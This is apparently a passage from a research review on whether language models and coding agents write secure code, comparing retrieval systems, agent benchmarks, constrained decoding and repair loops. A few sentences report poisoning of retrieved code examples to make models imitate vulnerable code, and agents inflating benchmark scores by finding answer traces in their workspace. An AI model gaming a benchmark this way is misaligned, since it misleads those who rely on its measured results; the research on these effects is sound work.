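*RESCUE* (Shi and Zhang, 2025) built a knowledge base from 704 known vulnerabilities and their fixes in Python, C and C++. GPT-4o summarised the fixes for each CWE as short guidelines, such as replacing `yaml.load()` with `yaml.safe_load()`. Program analysis then trimmed each code example to the statements that affect the fix or depend on it, which cut the average length from about 90 lines to 17.

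For each task, RESCUE first has the model write a draft and describe the likely vulnerability. It uses the description, the draft and the draft's library calls to find up to four likely CWEs, and then the best code examples within them. The final prompt contains an example and the guidelines for its CWE.

On the 94 tasks of CodeGuard+, which has unit tests and CodeQL checks, RESCUE raised the joint rate of six models by an average of 6.3 points. Shi and Zhang also removed or replaced parts of the system for three of the models. These are the joint rates:

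| Retrieved text | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Guidelines and trimmed code | 65.6% | 64.8% | 56.2% |
| Trimmed code only | 63.3% | 63.9% | 51.4% |
| Guidelines and untrimmed code | 61.0% | 62.6% | 52.7% |
| Raw vulnerabilities and fixes | 55.6% | 53.9% | 45.3% |

Removing the guidelines lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, and leaving the code untrimmed lowered them by 3.4. No version removed the code examples altogether, so the table can't show how well the guidelines would work alone. The last row matters most to the dispute about causes, because it shows that having the information somewhere in the prompt isn't enough. The raw data contains the fixes from which GPT-4o wrote the guidelines, yet two of the three models did worse with it than with no retrieval.

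The store had no entries for the weaknesses in 42 of the tasks. The joint rate still rose on these tasks by an average of 3.9 points across five models, compared with 8.7 points on the 52 tasks whose weaknesses the store covered. The results varied a lot between models. Llama gained 6.7 points on the uncovered weaknesses and lost 1.0 on the covered ones.

Shi and Zhang suggest that retrieved text can activate knowledge the model already has, even when the text concerns a different weakness. This is plausible, but they also offer two explanations that don't involve activation: related weaknesses share defences, and some guidelines apply widely. For example, a rule about checking lengths could teach a model something useful for several kinds of buffer overflow. They also didn't test a generic reminder. RESCUE's prompt has headings for security guidelines and secure code, and these headings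 alone may remind the model enough to produce 3.9 points, even without the entries below them.

Another experiment in the same paper is better evidence for activation. DeepSeek-V3 had a joint rate of 64.6% without retrieval, 69.7% with guidelines written by GPT-4o, and 71.5% with guidelines written by the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. It seems unlikely that DeepSeek-V3 learned much about security from Llama's summaries, although they were based on fixes by human developers.

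### Retrieval against a plain instruction

*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control. It tests models on Java's cryptography and secure-connection libraries, chosen because models may already know them and have learned both safe and unsafe ways to use them. Each model wrote 1,080 programs per condition, covering 12 kinds of task. The table shows the share of valid programs that misused a security function, where "valid" means only that the program compiled and used the required library.

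| Added to the request | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Instruction to write secure, modern code | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Entries found by BM25 | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Entries found by three dense retrievers | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Library documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |

For GPT-5.5, the instruction alone achieved most of the reduction in misuse that retrieval did. Better matching also did not always reduce misuse more. BM25 found an entry from a hand-picked reference set for only half of the task descriptions, compared with 86% to 92% for the dense retrievers, yet it reduced GPT-5.5's misuse slightly more than one of them did. This pattern is consistent with a model that knew most of the rules but needed prompting to apply them.

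The instruction and BM25 barely changed Llama's misuse, but dense retrieval halved it. Llama needed the right text, either because it lacked the facts or because it failed to pick out the ones the task called for. Library documentation helped much less than code examples, so any missing facts were probably about how to combine the calls safely rather than what each call does.

The differences between sources are uncertain because there were only 12 kinds of task. In another condition, the models received descriptions of known mistakes, and GPT-5.5 then made none of them in 1,016 valid programs. But the researchers were checking for those same mistakes, so the result provides little evidence about other flaws.

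### Why code examples help

Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026) compared rules with code more directly in *CAT-RAG*. Their store has about ten broad categories per language, such as file handling, each with a short list of rules and a code example. A small model picks the categories for each request. The percentages below are the average shares of programs in which static analysis found no flaw, for three open models and four languages.

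| Retrieved text | No flaw found |
|---|---|
| None | 62.2% |
| Rules for the task's language | 67.4% |
| Rules and code for the task's language | 75.2% |
| Rules for all four languages | 65.0% |
| Rules and code for all four languages | 62.6% |

Code in the target language more than doubled the gain from rules, and mixing in code from other languages removed nearly all of that gain. This suggests that retrieved text is more than a reminder, because if it were only that, these versions should have helped about equally. Abazar and colleagues think the mixed examples gave the models conflicting signals about how to write safe code in the target language.

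The extra gain from code may not come from knowledge, because models also imitate the examples they get. In *Give LLMs a Security Course*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) had four models write code using retrieved examples. When the researchers planted vulnerable examples that resembled the request, the share of programs with no detected flaw fell from 60.8% to 50.6%. The planted examples can't have removed any security knowledge from the models, so the models were probably imitating them. Kadam reports that a single poisoned example can compromise up to 48% of generated code. Secure examples may likewise help by giving the model safe code to copy.

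A model that copies a retrieved example also copies any security flaw in it. CAT-RAG's C example for opening files contains the same path-checking mistake that QwQ made after SecPI's training. The mistake lets an attacker reach a neighbouring folder whose name begins with the allowed folder's name.

Models also sometimes ignore what they retrieve. Abazar and colleagues found that in most of the Python cryptography cases they examined, the prompt explicitly advised against weak functions and the model used them anyway. In Java, the model followed the advice. Missing knowledge can't explain the Python failures, since the advice was in the prompt.

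### CodeGuarder without the target language

Lin and colleagues' own system, CodeGuarder, adds security entries to the ordinary code examples. A language model wrote the entries from about 12,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions, describing for each pair what the code does, what caused the flaw and how the developers fixed it. CodeGuarder splits a request into smaller tasks, retrieves two entries for each, and keeps the five tasks whose entries concern the flaws that models most often write.

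CodeGuarder's store of security knowledge had entries in C, C++, Java and Python, and in those languages it raised the share of programs with no detected flaw from 60.8% to 73.1%. Lin and colleagues then tested C#, JavaScript, PHP and Rust, for which the store had no entries, and the share still rose from 55.4% to 64.0%. The paper reports this second gain as 15.69%, which is relative to the starting rate. In percentage points, the gain was 8.7, about 70% of the 12.2-point gain in the covered languages.

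Lin and colleagues credit the transfer between languages to universal principles, such as avoiding weak random numbers. A model that applies a principle from a Java entry to PHP code must already know the PHP equivalent, so it supplies at least part of the defence itself. It could have learned the principle from the entries, or they could have only reminded it to apply what it already knew. This study, too, had no generic reminder for comparison, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

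RESCUE shows similar transfer under exploit tests. Its store has no Go or JavaScript, but the method raised three models' joint rates on CWEval tasks in those languages by 4 to 21 points, compared with 5 to 13 points in Python, C and C++. The tests were small (the percentages match 57 Go programs and 69 JavaScript programs per model), but nothing in the results suggests that the store has to contain the target language.

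CodeGuarder did badly on cross-site scripting, the flaw in `greet`. Across three test conditions, DeepSeek-V3 wrote 13 programs with this flaw, all in JavaScript, and CodeGuarder prevented it in only one. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the lack of JavaScript entries, but JavaScript programs as a whole improved by almost 9 points without them. CodeGuarder's ranking of entries may be partly responsible. It gives an entry about null pointers a weight of 0.40 and one about cross-site scripting 0.01, so advice on escaping is among the first to be dropped when a request has more than five parts.

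### What SEEK's graph adds

RESCUE and CodeGuarder can miss useful advice when no stored example resembles the task. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using the links between weaknesses in the CWE catalogue, which lists cross-site scripting, for example, as a kind of injection. Its graph has 969 weaknesses, with 964 real vulnerabilities and fixes attached.

In SEEK, a planning model predicts which weaknesses a task could trigger and writes a short vulnerable snippet for each. SEEK then searches only the entries attached to the predicted weakness and its more specific subtypes. If it finds none, it searches one level further down. A second model discards irrelevant matches and can restart planning once. If nothing useful remains, the code-writing model gets the original request unchanged.

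These are the results on CodeGuard+ with Gemma-4-31B, which did the planning, the selection and the coding:

| Version | Joint rate |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 64.7% |
| Flat search of the whole store | 73.4% |
| Flat search with selection | 73.8% |
| Graph search without selection | 76.0% |
| Complete system | 77.4% |

Flat retrieval produced 8.7 of the 12.8 points, and the graph and selection together added the other 4. Over five runs of 94 tasks, those 4 points are 19 more programs out of 470, so the graph's contribution is modest and somewhat uncertain. The graph narrows the search but adds no fixes to the store, so its benefit must come from better matching.

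Gadey and colleagues also report a joint rate of 85.2% on 23 tasks whose weaknesses have no fixes in the graph. They present this as evidence of generalisation but give no result for the same tasks without retrieval. The complete system averaged about 75% on the other 71 tasks, so the 23 were probably just easier.

They didn't test the planner's predictions without the retrieved fixes either. Since Gemma made the predictions itself, a prompt with only those predictions would show how much of the 12.8 points came from having it predict risks before coding.

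### Facts that have to come from outside

These systems mostly retrieve old, public knowledge. SEEK's fixes come from a dataset published in 2024, and several of the models it helps are from 2026 and may have seen the same fixes in training. Retrieval is necessary for knowledge such as a flaw disclosed last week, a change in how a library's new release behaves, or a hospital's rule that only a patient's own care team may open the patient's record.

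The version-number experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. In it, a list of suitable versions helped far more than a warning. But the researchers supplied the list directly rather than through a retriever, and most of the flaws were already public when the models were trained.

*Generating Mitigations for Downstream Projects to Neutralize Upstream Library Vulnerability* (2025) tests whether a model can protect existing code from newly disclosed library flaws. Its system, Lumen, combines knowledge of how to mitigate a flaw with information about the project that uses the library. With GPT-5.1, Lumen protected 17 of 19 vulnerable calls against seven flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff. This shows that a model can act on security facts it never saw in training, but it doesn't show how often a model would do so while writing a new program.

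The experiments on RESCUE, CodeGuarder, SEEK, CAT-RAG and the Java libraries don't test changed library behaviour or an organisation's private access rules. Researchers could test private rules directly by inventing one for the hospital and comparing the programs a model writes when given that rule, unrelated security advice or neither. For new flaws, they should compare results on the same project with and without the disclosure. *CVE-Factory* (2026) found that coding agents are less successful at repairing flaws newer than the model, and attributes this mainly to unfamiliar projects. An agent could therefore fail to repair a new flaw, even with a perfect description of it, because it doesn't know the project's code.

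## Coding agents and whole applications

A coding agent is a language model with tools for searching files, running commands and editing code over many steps. When an agent adds `greet` to an existing application, whether the function should escape the name depends on the application's templates. If the templates already escape everything they display, escaping the name twice makes the apostrophe in O'Brien appear on the page as a code such as `&#39;`. If they don't, leaving the name unescaped lets an attacker inject a script into the page. The request doesn't mention the templates, so the agent has to read them to find out.

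General programming skill also matters more in a large program. A model can know a rule and try to follow it, but fail to get the server running or to find where a check belongs. Weak programming skill is therefore another possible cause of insecure code, besides missing knowledge and knowledge not applied. It also affects the measurements, because nobody can run an exploit test on an application that doesn't start. A broken application lowers the joint rate whatever defences it contains, which accounts for part of Qwen2.5-14B's very low score on BaxBench.

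### BaxBench

*BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, one for each pairing of 28 scenarios with 14 environments. An environment is a programming language with a web framework. In each task, the model writes a whole server application from a specification. Functional tests send the application ordinary requests, and exploit tests attack it or check for flaws such as passwords stored as plain text.

The original study used three prompts: one that didn't mention security, one with a generic reminder, and one that listed the weaknesses relevant to the task. The third prompt shows what a model can do once someone else has found the risks, but few developers could write such a list.

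The recent joint rates from KAUGE and BRACE, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Gemma-4-31B, are about 34% without a reminder and up to about 42% with help.

Even these scores may be too high. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) generated new exploits for the same 28 scenarios, and these flagged security flaws in more than twice as many solutions as BaxBench's own exploits did. In 11 scenarios, the new exploits tested for the same vulnerability more thoroughly, for example with more kinds of attack. The researchers audited all 71 new exploits by hand and found only one unsound, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the difference.

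### SusVibes and real repositories

In BaxBench, models write applications from scratch, whereas most developers work on existing projects. To build SusVibes, the benchmark that Ilya Kabanov used, Zhao and colleagues looked for commits that fixed a vulnerability. They went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and had an agent write a request for that feature. Another agent then matched each line of the fixed code to something in the request. If a line went beyond the request, they removed more code and wrote a new request.

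The security tests were the ones developers had added with the fix. The old code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed code had to pass both. The current version has 186 Python tasks. The reference solutions change an average of 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines.

Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent software, produced working code for 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions were also secure. In one task, it wrote a password check for the web framework Django. When an account had no usable password, the function returned at once instead of taking as long as a real check, so an attacker who times the responses can find out which usernames exist. The function returns correct results, so only someone who considers its timing would notice the flaw.

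The prompt behind these figures already included a generic security reminder. Zhao and colleagues also tried two stronger kinds of guidance with the same agent. The percentages correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Guidance | Working | Working and secure | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| Agent first picks likely weaknesses from a list | 93 | 27 | 29% |
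| Correct weakness named | 103 | 28 | 27% |

Only the first of these strategies lowered functional correctness by 7 points, though the paper's introduction attributes that drop to all of them. Naming the correct weakness lowered it by less than 2 points. The gains of five and six secure solutions are too small to rank the methods.

Naming the correct weakness helped little on SusVibes, where 75 of the 103 working solutions written with that hint were still vulnerable. On the single functions of SecCodePLT, the same kind of hint reduced GPT-4o's rate of insecure code to 1.2%. Failure to recognise the type of risk therefore can't be the main obstacle on SusVibes. An agent given a name such as "observable timing discrepancy" (CWE-208) must still work out which branch of which function returns too early. That takes knowledge of the project and skill in reading code, as well as knowledge of security.

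### Agents in 2026

The security company Endor Labs keeps a leaderboard based on SusVibes, with 200 tasks. These are some of the results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, dated February to May 2026:

| Agent software | Model | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% |
| Cursor | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% |
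| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% |
| Cursor | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |

The two rows for GPT-5.5 nearly isolate the effect of programming performance, because the model is the same. It completed 22 percentage points more of the tasks in Cursor than in Codex, but the joint rate rose by only 1.6 points. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* gives its scores an uncertainty of 2 to 3 points, so that rise may be noise. If every solution in Cursor had worked and the same share of working solutions had been secure, the joint rate would still have been only 28%. Broken code was a serious problem for Qwen on BaxBench, but it explains little of current agents' failures on SusVibes. Weak programming could still explain some of the failed defences in code that otherwise works.

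Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents and so benefits from low scores, but the errors it has reported in its own results had raised the agents' scores. *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that some scores, especially those of Claude Opus 4.8, were inflated because agents had found traces of the answer in their workspace or recalled the project's published fix. The large gap between working and secure code remained after a re-evaluation.

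The newest results are no better. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven languages, made from 150 vulnerabilities. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 25.1%.

All these tasks come from real vulnerabilities, so agents should write insecure code less often on ordinary feature requests. In tests by Rahman and colleagues, about a third of agents' working solutions were insecure, compared with 72% for GPT-5.5 in Cursor on SusVibes.

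### When the defence is in another file

An agent working in a repository could look up how the project handles a risk. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents do this and whether it helps. They built 145 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects and marked the safeguards, their term for the code that enforces the relevant rule.

One task is to write the part of an image library that reads the dimensions of a GIF file. A width of zero leads to a division by zero, and the library's other image readers check for it and reject the file. GPT-5.4 left out this check in every run with four kinds of context that contained no such check. When the context included the library's Targa reader, which has the check, GPT-5.4 reproduced it in every run. The model must already have had the knowledge that dividing by zero is an error, so the Targa code probably served as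 a reminder, or as evidence that this library rejects such files.

Across the benchmark, withholding a safeguard lowered the joint rate by up to 8.1 points. Security-themed code from another project had almost no effect, so the safeguard's content mattered more than its security theme. But coding agents saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of their runs. This is close to a failure to recognize the risk, since an agent that doesn't notice a risk has no reason to search for how the project handles it.

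Reading more of the repository can also make an agent's code less secure. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested five coding agents on 20 tasks in C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions with the same request, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other. With insecure code nearby, the share of solutions that compiled and withstood the attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, depending on the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%.

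That drop alone doesn't show that the agents knew the defence, because the secure version of the project contained an example to copy. Sun and colleagues provide two better pieces of evidence. When shown their own vulnerable solutions and asked to look for bugs, the agents identified the actual flaw in 69.9% of cases, which takes knowledge. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in 76.5% of cases, though an explanation given afterwards may be wrong.

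The other evidence comes from 96 server applications that agents wrote from scratch. The joint rate was 3.4 points lower on average when the project also contained unrelated applications with insecure code than when it was otherwise empty. Like the effect of irrelevant words in CrowdStrike's prompts, this drop suggests that in those few cases the agent could have written the defence and didn't. An instruction not to copy bugs restored Claude Opus 5 to its earlier level but made no difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

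The same habit may explain an odd result from Wu and colleagues. Their agents had to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of the project. The larger tasks produced fewer working solutions, yet the joint rate stayed level or rose between the smallest task and the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the agent to reproduce the original flaw, whereas an agent that designs a whole module chooses its own checks.

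### Blocking insecure code as the model writes it

Some methods don't rely on the model to notice anything. In constrained decoding, a program checks each possible next token against a set of rules, sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest:

*p*′(token) = *p*(token) / (total probability of all allowed tokens)

DeepGuard's tally is a softer version because it makes some tokens less likely without ruling them out. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, cites SCodeGen as a system that steers code generation this way.

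A looser rule about what a model may write next shows more about what the model has learned, but it protects the user less. Suppose that after `"<h1>Hello, " +` one model gives `name` a probability of 70%, `escape` 25% and `str` 5%. A second model, trained on almost no examples of escaping, gives them 95%, 0.01% and 4.99%. If the rule allows only `escape`, both models write safe code, so the result doesn't show whether either had learned to escape. If the rule only forbids `name`, the first model writes `escape` 83% of the time, while the second nearly always writes `str`, and `str(name)` is as unsafe as `name`.

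Rules of this kind suit flaws visible in the next few tokens. They are harder to write for a missing permission check, because no single token is wrong. A rule that always requires `escape` would cause double escaping in an application whose templates already escape their output.

### Repair after a failed check

A system can also let the model finish, look for vulnerabilities and send the code back for repair. Cheng studied this cycle, called Detect–Repair–Verify, in a paper from March 2026. The study used web applications that language models had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python, with functional and exploit tests. In some settings, repeating the cycle produced more secure, working code than a single repair. The benefit was uneven for whole projects and clearer for single files, where repairs were also the most trustworthy. The vulnerability reports usually included the flaw's location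 and how to fix it, but even detailed reports didn't always lead to a secure program. A model that fails when given the diagnosis probably lacks programming skill or knowledge of the project.

How much repair improves the code depends heavily on the quality of the check. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini repair its CWEval programs over five rounds with four kinds of feedback. The middle column shows the improvement in security according to each check, and the last column shows the change in the joint rate on hidden tests, both in percentage points.

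| Feedback | Improvement by its own measure | Change in joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON, their own system | 33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL's findings | 5.0 | +6.7 |
| A model's judgement of the source code | 16.0 | 0 |
| Tests with expected results written by a model | 11.8 | −1.7 |

In FALCON, a model writes scripts that attack the program without predicting what should happen. The system runs them, discards any that fake a result, and checks a record of what the program did. It uses fixed rules for 21 kinds of violation to decide the clear cases and a model to decide the rest. The coding model then gets the attack, the record and the reason for the verdict.

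GPT-5.4-mini served as programmer, attacker and judge, so no stronger model supplied the security knowledge. The same model gained nothing from judging source code. It probably lacked information about how its own program behaves under attack more than it lacked security rules. The 21 rules did add some outside knowledge, so the experiment doesn't rule out missing knowledge as an explanation. The gains were much smaller on SusVibes, where GPT-5.4's joint rate rose from 20.3% to 25.3%, averaged over three kinds of agent software.

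A more direct test would compare how well a model repairs a program when told only that a security test failed and when given a full diagnosis. To succeed without the diagnosis, the model has to find both the flaw and the defence itself. If it succeeds only with the diagnosis, it had failed to find at least one of them. Researchers would have to limit attempts, since a model with a 20% chance of guessing the right repair on each try would succeed within five independent tries 67% of the time.

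It is unknown how well a current model would repair code if told only that it had failed, because all four kinds of feedback in the table give more information than that. The nearest comparisons conflict. GPT-4o repaired code almost as well from CodeQL's short message as from a full explanation, but the two models in SecReason did much better when the warning included a fix. Even the short messages named the flaw.

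### Defences that nobody requested

An agent that leaves out a defence has arguably done what the user asked. Whether the model or the specification is at fault depends on whether the agent could have worked out that the defence was needed. Yu and colleagues had experts judge this for each of their 145 tasks. The security requirement followed from the request and the file being edited in 38 tasks, from other code in the project in 99, and from neither in only 8.

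Kimi-K3 was clearly at fault in one of Wu and colleagues' tasks. It had to rebuild a service that imports archives, and the specification said to parse each entry as YAML, a text format for data. It used a default parser that lets an uploaded file create arbitrary Java objects. It wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe parser, which also meets the specification and which no user would have objected to.

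Other defences need a decision that only the owner of the application can make, such as which personal details a page may show to other users. The six agents' success rates follow this division fairly well. Their joint rate was 34% for memory safety, where the check usually belongs beside the code that needs it, and 0.7% (one success in 144 attempts) for flaws that expose information.

Wu and colleagues also reran four of the agents with a one-sentence request for secure code. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and those of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 rose by about 16 points, with almost no change in how many solutions worked. These three agents had the knowledge and skill to write many of the defences they had left out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1 point. Its failures often involved basic mistakes, such as calls meant for a different version of a library, which suggest missing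 knowledge or weak programming.

Most solutions were still insecure after the reminder, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack security knowledge. That is plausible for memory safety and file paths, where the three models that improved reached only about 50%. It is less convincing for information exposure, which stayed near the bottom, because an agent can understand access control and still not know which details a particular company considers private. A human programmer would ask, but Wu and colleagues had disabled the tools that let the agents ask the user questions.
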